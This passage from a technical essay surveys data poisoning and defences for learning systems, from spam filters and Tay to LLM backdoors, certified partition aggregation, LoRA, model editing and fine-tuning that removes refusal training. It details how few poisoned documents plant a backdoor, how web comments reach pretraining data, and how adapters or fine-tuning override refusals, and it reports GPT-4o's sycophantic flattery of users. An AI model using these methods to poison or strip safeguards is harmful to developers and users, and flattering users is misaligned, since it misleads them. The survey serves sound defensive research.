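Enlarging the core blocks more false messages but also more true ones. In the last column of the table, *o* is protected, and the fraud fails. But if the company does buy Brann, every accurate message about the purchase contradicts the core, and the assistant rejects it. More messages from other honest senders don't help, because the operator does not take the number of messages into account. If *o* was false from the start, for example because of a typing error, no input can correct it.

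The 2023 paper studies a compromise called two-level credibility-limited revision. When an input has middling credibility, the agent gives up the contrary belief but doesn't accept the input. A true report about Brann would then raise a doubt, but so would a forged message. If core beliefs could be revised this way, an attacker could erase them one at a time without getting the agent to accept any lie.

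A core can also be wrong because it contradicts itself. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) proves that if the framework allows an agent to hold inconsistent beliefs, no operator satisfies all the postulates of credibility-limited revision, one of which requires every revision to produce a consistent result. An agent that already believes a contradiction and receives another as input ends up with a contradiction whether it accepts the input or keeps its old beliefs. The theory therefore requires consistent starting beliefs, much as Biba had to assume that the starting state was sound.

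All these operators base their decision on the agent's beliefs and what the sentence claims, regardless of who sent it. The assistant gives the finance director and a stranger the same answer about Brann. Correcting a mistaken core belief therefore requires an authorised channel, separate from ordinary input, that can change the core.

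## Poisoned training data and the gating of updates

A belief-revision operator can refuse a sentence that contradicts its core, but a statistical learner has no such test, because each training example shifts its weights a little and no single example contradicts them. Anyone who can add examples to the training set can therefore change the weights, by what Biba called indirect sabotage. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, pointed out that an attacker usually cannot get into an existing training database but may well be able to supply new data for it. Their examples were web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks), which collect malware samples for training.

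### Early attacks on detectors and spam filters

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, distinguished causative attacks, which change a learner through its training data, from exploratory attacks, which look for inputs it gets wrong without changing the learner. They warned that causative attacks are easier against a system that keeps training while in service, because an attacker can steer it slowly enough that the change is hard to notice.

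They worked this out exactly for a simple intrusion detector. The detector represents each network event as a point, computes the mean of its training points, and classifies everything within a distance *R* of the mean as normal. As a safeguard, it retrains only on points it already classifies as normal. An attacker who wants it to accept a target point outside this sphere submits a point just inside the edge, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts the submitted point, and the mean moves toward the target.

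If the mean rests on *n* points, one more point at distance *R* moves it by *R*/(*n* + 1). Suppose the detector starts with *N* honest points and the attacker adds *M* points, one per retraining. The total shift, measured in radii, is

*D* = 1/(*N* + 1) + 1/(*N* + 2) + … + 1/(*N* + *M*) ≤ ln((*N* + *M*)/*N*)

and rearranging gives the attacker's minimum effort:

*M* ≥ *N*(*e*ᴰ − 1)

If the detector starts with 1,000 legitimate points, an attacker needs at least 649 attack points to move the sphere by half a radius and about 6,390 to move it by two radii. More legitimate data at the start increases the number of attack points needed, but the safeguard never stops the attack, because the detector checks each new point against a boundary that earlier attack points have already moved. Barreno and colleagues chose a deliberately naive detector and let the attacker supply all the new data. Legitimate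 traffic arriving between the attack points would slow the drift.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues from the same Berkeley group then attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's incoming mail. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of *s*/(*s* + *h*), where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. For example, if "quarterly" appears in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages, its score is 0. An attacker now sends 101 messages that each contain an entire dictionary, and the organisation files them as spam. The word is then in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, so its score rises to about 0.91.

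The attack messages were correctly labelled as spam, so checking the labels would not have helped. In the experiments, attack messages making up 1 per cent of a training set of 10,000 caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail, enough that most people would switch the filter off. The attack was more conspicuous than the 1 per cent figure suggests, because the messages were very long. When they made up 2 per cent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

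A second attack was meant to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words in the message and sends spam containing them. When 300 such spam messages were added to a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30 per cent of the words changed how the filter classified 12 of the 20 target messages.

### Tay and GPT-4o

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. Tay began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours of its release. A company spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply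 Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

Tay is a standard example of users poisoning a learning system, but some of its output involved no learning. *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016) reports that users found they could make Tay repost a message by tweeting "repeat after me" with it. Such an echo doesn't change the system's stored state. eWeek describes Tay as first parroting people and later generating offensive conversations of its own. The later behavior would fit learning, though it is hard to tell how much Tay had absorbed. A developer can stop the echoing by removing the feature, but fixing poisoned learning requires undoing what the system learned.

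In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, though no attacker was involved. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in this stage of training the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate the answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT, so users' ratings could now influence the weights. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

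Before release, offline tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

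The trial with users was a weak check because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a trial that counts such ratings.

Tay's abusers and ChatGPT's users call for different defences. Malicious data often comes from a minority who behave unlike everyone else, so a developer can try to filter them out or limit their influence. The ChatGPT ratings were presumably sincere, but they recorded only whether people liked an answer at the time, and OpenAI also needed to know whether it was good for them. Discarding unusual ratings would not have corrected this bias, because the ordinary ratings shared it. OpenAI would have needed to measure sycophancy separately and block the release if the result was bad.

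### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

For a long time researchers measured poison as a share of the training data. Barreno and colleagues cite a theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that, in general, a learner can keep its error rate to ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training points. For an error rate of 1 per cent, that is just under 1 per cent of the data. Large language models looked fairly safe by this measure, because developers train larger models on more text, and even 0.1 per cent of it would be more than most attackers could write.

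Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Their trigger was a short string meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens (word fragments).

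The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. They measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

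The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

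The result does not contradict Kearns and Li, because their theorem concerns a learner's overall error rate, which a backdoor hardly affects. Clean text never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the association. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

They found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again the number of poisoned samples largely determined the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended effect occurs. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the language switch from between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether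 the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they fitted the formula

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

where *n* is the number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. With 20 poisoned examples, this gives 61 per cent for a set of 1,000 and 49 per cent for a set of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data thus removes only about a fifth of the effect. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit their results equally well.

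The study covers simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, which is of limited use to an attacker. It does not include a full attack on a finished assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English then almost removed the backdoor, and 50 to 100 such examples weakened it considerably in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This fine-tuning directly targeted the planted behaviour, but a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot target it as precisely. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive realistic safety training as inconclusive.

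Would 250 documents get into a training set at all? Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments posted on other people's web pages. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most pretraining text, and simulated the attack offline so as not to contaminate real sites. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

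- 3.4 per cent of pages had comments.
- 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text.
- 5.5 per cent of the pages carrying them then passed the filters for language and quality.

The product is about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Online advertisements did not work as a route because their text never reached the plain-text version.

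This calculation combines two studies that used different kinds of poison. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them total about 9,400 words, far less than the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would be enough. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this step removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted factual claims.

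Planted claims are therefore the more realistic threat, and Graf and colleagues tested them separately. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included a small share of passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models became more likely to prefer the favoured company, and at the higher poison rates the effect was about the same across model sizes. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model retained about 40 per cent of the effect and the 709-million-parameter model less than 15 per cent. This is encouraging for larger models, but the experiment fixed the share of poison, not the number of documents. Even its lowest share, 0.001 per cent of tokens, was six times the share that had been enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model.

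*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also sets the amount of poison as a share of tokens, and uses gibberish and unprompted switches into French as the poison. Its scaling curves measure how well the resulting models predict clean text, so they show general damage to a model but cannot reveal a backdoor that leaves those predictions unaffected.

### Testing data and updates before they take effect

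The most direct defence is to measure what each piece of data does to the learner and reject whatever does harm. Nelson and colleagues called their version Reject On Negative Impact. To judge a message, it:

1. draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing pool;
2. trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one;
3. counts how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong;
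4. repeats this five times, averages the results, and rejects the message if the average damage is too great.

The training set is limited to 20 messages so that adding one more has a visible effect on the filter. Each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 therefore caught every dictionary message without a false alarm. The method failed against the attack on a single future message, such as the competitor's bid, because the test messages included nothing like it.

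Backdoors pose the same difficulty for language models. When Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned Pythia model on standard benchmarks, no score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. To detect the backdoor, a test would have to include the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Testing documents one at a time is also infeasible for pretraining. Each test needs at least one extra training run, and the effect of one document among billions would be too small to distinguish from noise.

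Developers therefore test whole updates. The procedure resembles a Clark-Wilson transformation, in that outside data reaches the version in service only through a step that can refuse it:

1. The current version stays in service while a separate copy trains on the new data.
2. The developer runs the copy on a fixed set of test cases that outside contributors cannot change.
3. If it passes, a small share of users try it, and the developer watches measures that played no part in training.
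4. The copy replaces the current version only if it passes every check. Otherwise the developer discards it and investigates the data.

Barreno and colleagues proposed the second step for intrusion detectors. Their test set would contain known intrusions, variants of them, and random points nearby, and a sudden rise in missed intrusions would suggest that someone had tampered with the training. The test cases and the program that swaps the versions are part of the trusted base. If outside data can change the test set, an attacker can poison both the update and the test set used to check it.

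Developers should compare each update with a fixed standard as well as with the previous version. If they let each update score up to half a point lower than the last, to allow for chance, a patient attacker could lower the score by five points over ten updates without failing a single check. The intrusion detector with the moving sphere had the same weakness.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update went through most of these steps but was still sycophantic when released, because no test covered sycophancy. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even when user trials look good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it recurs. Unlike a Clark-Wilson certificate, though, a test suite covers only the cases that someone thought to include. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of a backdoor whose trigger an attacker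 chose because no one would think to test it.

### Limiting the influence of each contribution

Some defences limit the effect a small amount of data can have, without judging which data is bad. Robust aggregation does this when several parties each compute an update and a central program combines them. Suppose eight parties propose changing a weight by about 0.1 and a ninth, an attacker, proposes −10. The average is about −1.0, so one party has reversed the direction of the change. The median is still about 0.1, and it stays within the range of the honest proposals as long as attackers are less than half of the group.

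An attacker can still pull the median towards one end of that range, and many small pulls add up. The method also depends on knowing who the parties are, because someone who can open a hundred accounts can become the majority. And it discards honest contributors whose data is unusual, such as the only hospital that treats a rare disease. Methods that filter individual examples during training have similar limits. Levine and Feizi (2020) note in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that one such method, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, provably produces a model close to the one clean data would produce, but only under assumptions about how the clean data is distributed.

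Levine and Feizi's own method needs no such assumptions. It divides the training set into *k* non-overlapping shards, trains a separate classifier on each, and combines their predictions by vote. It assigns each example to a shard by hashing the example's content, so adding or removing an example changes only one shard and therefore at most one vote. If the assignment depended on position in a list, inserting one example at the top could move every later example to a different shard.

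The guarantee follows from this. Suppose that for a given input the winning class has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*. The worst that one changed vote can do is move from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After *r* examples have come or gone, the lead is still at least

*a* − *b* − 2*r*

and the winner keeps its place as long as this is positive. If ties go to the winner, it may also be zero. The answer is therefore certain not to change for any *r* up to (*a* − *b*)/2, rounded down. If ties go to the runner-up, the lead has to start one vote higher, so the limit is (*a* − *b* − 1)/2, again rounded down. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed ordering of the classes, and apply the test to every rival class, so that a third-placed class which wins ties cannot slip through.

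Suppose 50 classifiers label a photograph, with 30 voting "cat", 14 "dog" and 6 "deer", and ties go to "cat". The lead is 16 votes, so the certificate covers 8 changes to the training data, each adding or removing one example. After 8 changes the vote is at worst 22 to 22 and "cat" still wins, but a ninth could make it 21 to 23. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, since it removes one example and adds another, possibly in different shards, so the certificate covers 4 edits. The certificate holds whatever the poisoned examples contain and however well the attacker knows the system.

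It also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not already fool classifiers trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. If the correct class leads by 16 votes when classifiers trained on clean data vote on the triggered photograph, then 8 poisoned examples cannot make the ensemble misclassify it.

The shards have to be completely separate. The training recipe Levine and Feizi started from rescaled images with constants computed over the entire data set, even when it trained on a small subset. One poisoned image could have affected every classifier through those constants, so Levine and Feizi recomputed them for each shard. They also sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds, so that an unchanged shard always produces the same classifier.

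This method lowers accuracy because each classifier is trained on only a fraction of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs for training, in ten categories). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions against which at least half of the test images were certified with the correct label.

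| Data set | Shards | Average images per shard | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy enough that a classifier learns something useful from fifty examples, and the vote corrects most of the individual errors. On photographs, the classifiers become so weak that adding more of them lowers the certificate. With 1,000 shards, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images, so there is nothing to certify for the typical image. Even the best CIFAR-10 result tolerates only 9 changes in 50,000, at an accuracy that few users would accept.

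Results can be much better if part of the data is trustworthy. If an attacker can change labels but not images, each classifier can learn from all the images while using only its own shard's labels. With 1,000 shards, this version reached 89.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 false labels. The assumption would suit a company that takes its own photographs and hires outsiders to label them, but not one that collects pictures from the web.

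*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example to train several classifiers, assigned by a fixed plan. Further gains may be small. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to get an input right, then a training set of *N* examples can tolerate an amount of poison at most proportional to *N*/*n*. Partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of this limit if its classifiers learn as efficiently as possible, since it can make *N*/*n* shards that are each just large enough. The conjecture is unproven in general, but it fits the results above, since digits take few examples to learn and photographs take many.

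### Why large models are not trained this way

Language models need so much data that *N*/*n* is small. To certify an answer against the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, the winning answer needs a lead of 500 votes, so a developer would need at least 500 models even if they always agreed. Splitting the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens among them would give each model 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, which could barely write a coherent paragraph. Every answer would also require running all 500 models. Since two good answers rarely use the same words, the models would have to vote on each token separately, and each token would need its own certificate. No developer appears to have pretrained a large language model this way.

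Voting makes more sense for fine-tuning, particularly where the output is a simple choice such as whether to refuse a request. To withstand 90 poisoned examples, the number in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, the vote needs a lead of 180. A developer could divide 100,000 fine-tuning examples into 180 shards of about 556 and train one version of the model on each. In practice the developer would need more shards, because the versions will not always agree. The certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data, since all the versions start from the same pretrained weights and would share any backdoor in them. The vote would not have helped with GPT-4o either. If most users reward flattery, most shards contain the same bias, and the versions trained on them will agree on the wrong answer by a wide margin.

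## Frozen weights with learned additions

Screening data and testing updates both miss harm that nobody thought to look for. A designer can instead freeze the trusted weights and put all new learning in an addition that the owner can later remove. Training on poisoned data then cannot alter the trusted weights, though it can still change the model's behaviour, because the answers also depend on the addition.

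### Penalties on changing important weights

The first methods of this kind guarded against accidents. A network that learns task A and then task B usually loses A, because training on B overwrites weights that A needs. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which makes the weights that matter to A harder to move. While learning B, the network minimises

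*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here *L*_B is the error on B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight *i* after learning A, and λ sets how much A matters relative to B. *F*ᵢ, which comes from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information, estimates how quickly performance on A gets worse as weight *i* moves. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and it pulls harder on the weights that matter more for A.

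The DeepMind team tested this on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Networks trained the ordinary way forgot the earlier tasks. Equally stiff springs on every weight reduced the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn new tasks, while elastic weight consolidation let the network keep the old tasks and learn new ones. In a harder test, networks learned ten Atari games in sequence, scoring up to 1 per game for reaching human level. Networks trained the ordinary way never reached a total of 1. Those trained with elastic weight consolidation learned several games but did worse than ten separate networks. A replication under the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting on digit tasks, with slightly slower learning of new ones.

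The penalty resists changes to a weight but does not prevent them. Suppose the error on the new data falls at a constant rate *g* as a weight moves away from its old value. The weight then settles at a shift of *g*/(λ*F*), where the penalty balances the reduction in error. If λ*F* is 4, the weight moves by 0.5 when *g* is 2 and by 5 when *g* is 20. An attacker who controls enough of the new data can therefore move even an important weight.

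The estimates of importance can also be wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of a trained game-playing network, only in directions that *F* indicated would not affect its score. This did as much damage as noise spread over all the weights in inverse proportion to their estimated importance. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. A further problem for a trusted core is that *F* is calculated from examples of the old task. If those examples include few dangerous requests, *F* may assign low importance to the weights that produce refusals, leaving them free to change.

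### Adapters

The hard version of this protection excludes the trusted weights from training altogether. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most common way to do this for language models. They replace a weight matrix *W*₀ with

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

and train only *B* and *A*. If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where the rank *r* is small. *B* starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

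Hu and colleagues wanted to save memory and storage. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a rank-4 adapter took up 35 megabytes, while the model took up 350 gigabytes. A hundred customised versions therefore needed about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Freezing the weights also protects their integrity, since the training program never writes to *W*₀.

A two-by-two case shows how little this guarantees about behaviour. Suppose the first input number is 1 for a dangerous request and the second is 1 for an ordinary one. The outputs are a score for refusing and a score for complying, and the model does whichever scores higher. The trusted matrix and a rank-1 adapter are:

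```
W0 = |  1   0 |      B = | -1 |      A = |  1   0 |
     |  0   1 |          |  1 |

BA = | -1   0 |      W0 + BA = |  0   0 |
     |  1   0 |                |  1   1 |
```

| Request | Input | Output of *W*₀ | Added by *BA* | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | (1, 0) | (1, 0), refuse | (−1, 1) | (0, 1), comply |
| Ordinary | (0, 1) | (0, 1), comply | (0, 0) | (0, 1), comply |

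The adapter reverses only the decision on dangerous requests. All four numbers in *W*₀ stay the same, so a digest of *W*₀ would still match the one on record. If the input had a third number that was 1 only when a certain word appeared, an adapter could respond to that number alone, creating a backdoor.

A model's behaviour can change even when its original weights are frozen, because the frozen matrix *W*₀ is only one term of a sum and training can still change the other term, *BA*. A small rank limits what *BA* can be, but the limit disappears as the rank grows. At full rank, *BA* can be any matrix, including one that cancels *W*₀ and replaces it with something else. Hu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it lets adapters approach the flexibility of ordinary fine-tuning.

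### Frozen parts with changing inputs

A developer can also freeze part of a network and train the rest. The frozen part still computes the same function, but trained layers before it can change its input and therefore its output. For example, if a frozen neuron triples its input and training changes that input from 1 to −1, the neuron's output changes from 3 to −3.

Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, took a small image classifier trained on everyday objects and retrained it on photographed digits. In one test, he froze 70 per cent of its units and cut every connection from the trainable units into the frozen ones, but kept the connections in the other direction. The network retained 57 per cent accuracy on the old task and reached about 81 per cent on the new one. When he left the incoming connections in place, the network retained less accuracy on the old task with carefully chosen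 frozen units than with randomly chosen ones.

Cutting those connections applies Biba's strict integrity policy inside a network, with the frozen units as High and the trainable units as Low. The frozen units then compute the same values for a given outside input, no matter what the rest of the network learns. The cuts themselves reduce accuracy on the old task. With only 40 per cent of the units frozen, the isolated core retained 19 per cent accuracy, less than the 33 per cent Aguilar got by retraining the whole network at a much lower learning rate.

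Transformers, the networks behind current language models, don't allow such a clean separation, because every layer reads from and adds to one shared running representation. Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, 150 invented facts at a learning rate chosen to make older knowledge hard to retain. He then measured its lowest accuracy across three older multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

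| What stayed frozen | Accuracy on the worst older test |
|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 57.7% |
| Nothing | 26.3% |
| The attention layers | 35.6% |
| The attention layers and a random 35% of the other main weights | 42.6% |
| The attention layers and the 35% that Aguilar's score selected | 50.2% |

All the retrained versions learned about 99 per cent of the new facts, so freezing reduced forgetting with almost no loss of learning. Even the best choice of weights still lost several points, however. A developer who needs an isolated core in a language model could run the complete original model alongside the adapted one and use the original for the protected decision. This doubles much of the running cost, and the decision cannot use anything the adapter has learned.

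### Edits that avoid stored associations

Sometimes the owner needs to change one fact stored in the weights without changing the others. A common approach treats a weight matrix *W* in a language model as a table of associations. An input vector *k*, the key, encodes a prompt such as "the latest Olympic Games were held in", and the output *v* = *Wk* encodes the answer. An edit adds a matrix Δ to *W* so that the chosen key produces a new answer.

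Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict these edits so that they have no effect on stored keys. They collect the keys to preserve as the columns of a matrix *K*₀, with the corresponding answers in *V*₀, and compute a projection matrix *P* such that *PK*₀ = 0. They apply Δ*P* in place of Δ, and the old associations survive:

(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀ + Δ(*PK*₀) = *WK*₀ = *V*₀

This holds for the keys in *K*₀ and for any weighted sum of them. For other inputs it promises nothing. In the two-by-two example, suppose the only preserved key is the dangerous request, (1, 0). Then *P* sets the first column of any edit to zero, which erases the hostile adapter completely. But the following edit passes through unchanged:

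```
Edit = |  0  -4 |      W0 + Edit = |  1  -4 |
       |  0   4 |                  |  0   5 |
```

The request with key (1, 0) still gives (1, 0), a refusal. A dangerous request phrased so that its key is (1, 0.5) used to give (1, 0.5), also a refusal, but it now gives (−1, 2.5), and the model complies. Whoever chooses *K*₀ therefore has to include every phrasing that matters.

Nobody has a list of everything a real model knows, so Fang and colleagues estimate *K*₀ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. *P* has to leave some directions free for the edit, but *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the sampled keys normally cover every direction at least slightly, so an exact *P* would be zero and would block all edits. Fang and colleagues therefore treat directions that the keys barely use as unused, which means each edit slightly disturbs the preserved answers. Liu and colleagues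 measured this disturbance over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and found that it kept growing and often exceeded that of older methods with no projection.

The equation also covers only the matrix being edited. *MuEdit* (2026) describes the guarantee as preserving the associations "at the edited linear map". Editors usually change several layers, and a prompt contains many words whose keys are not in *K*₀. Changes to one layer's output for those words can alter the keys that reach the next layer, as with Aguilar's frozen neurons.

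Fang and colleagues' method still did much better than earlier editing methods. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 65.7 per cent for a leading earlier method. On prompts about closely related facts, which should not have changed, the share of correct preferences fell from 89.5 per cent to 67.9 per cent with their method and to 51.6 per cent with the earlier one. On a second set of questions, their method did not lower the score for unrelated facts.

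Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000, the success rate had fallen to about half in all four models they followed. One model later recovered almost fully and another partly, but they could not establish why. Llama 3 8B's score on a test of when to refuse fell sharply after about 5,000 edits, although none of the edits was meant to affect refusals. They could not reliably edit two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, even at the start.

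Researchers dispute how much of the protection comes from the projection. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that *P* was nearly the identity matrix at its default setting, so it left most edits almost unchanged. Switching it off made little difference, but changing the strength of the method's penalty on large edits made a large difference. A stricter projection protected neighbouring facts better but made the edits work less well. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, as were Liu and colleagues, but the two findings are consistent, since a projection that removes very little will also leak. Both teams' remedies restore a penalty, and Yang and colleagues weight theirs by Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does.

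Other editors leave the matrix unchanged and store corrections in a separate module. SERAC uses an external memory with a small corrective model, while GRACE uses a list of keys and replacement values. When no correction applies, the original model answers as before, so the guarantee depends on how the editor determines whether one applies. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, GRACE scored 78 per cent on facts that should not change, slightly above AlphaEdit's 73, but only 22 per cent of its edits succeeded, compared with almost all of AlphaEdit's. All these editors store whatever answer they receive, so they protect a forged correction as well as a true one.

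### Safety training and fine-tuning

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and their customers then fine-tune the models for particular jobs. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can undo the refusal training, both in open models and in a closed one that customers could fine-tune only through the developer's paid service. Other researchers found the same with adapters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, summarise the findings as showing that ten to a hundred harmful examples are enough. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) notes that safety can decline even when the fine-tuning data contains nothing harmful, so customers can weaken a model's safety without intending to.

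*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) lists several countermeasures that fine-tuning providers can use without freezing any weights. One mixes safety examples into the customer's data, and another alternates between training on the customer's task and training on safety. A third uses a backdoor for defence: the provider trains the model to refuse dangerous requests whenever a secret phrase is present, then adds that phrase to every prompt.

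Freezing seemed promising because researchers had traced refusal to particular parts of a model. In 2025 Li and colleagues identified a band of middle layers that distinguish malicious requests from others. Freezing these layers during fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and backdoor data largely preserved refusal. Lee and colleagues asked whether freezing would also stop an attacker who trains on openly harmful examples and knows which layers are frozen.

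The experiments used six models from four families, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. After an attack had removed a model's refusals, the attacked model ran alongside the original on the same prompts, with its internal state at one layer replaced by the original's. This made little difference up to a certain depth, but beyond it the attacked model began refusing again, which suggested that the layers up to that depth were the ones to protect. In Llama 3.1 8B, these were the first 18 of 32 layers.

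Lee and colleagues then froze those layers and repeated the attack with a hundred harmful examples. Refusal of the dangerous test requests fell from at least 91 per cent in the original models to at most 3 per cent in the partly frozen ones. Refusal was similarly low when they froze the same number of layers elsewhere, and also low, between 0 and 19 per cent, when they froze the bands that Li and colleagues had published. In Llama, the depth at which the original model's state restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. The attack had changed the layers that could still be trained, and these were enough to override the frozen layers' output.

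A simple classifier could still separate harmful from harmless prompts using the attacked models' internal states. The information that a request was dangerous remained in the network, but the later layers no longer turned it into a refusal. Models that had never received safety training separated the prompts almost as well, so this result does not show that the safety training survived.

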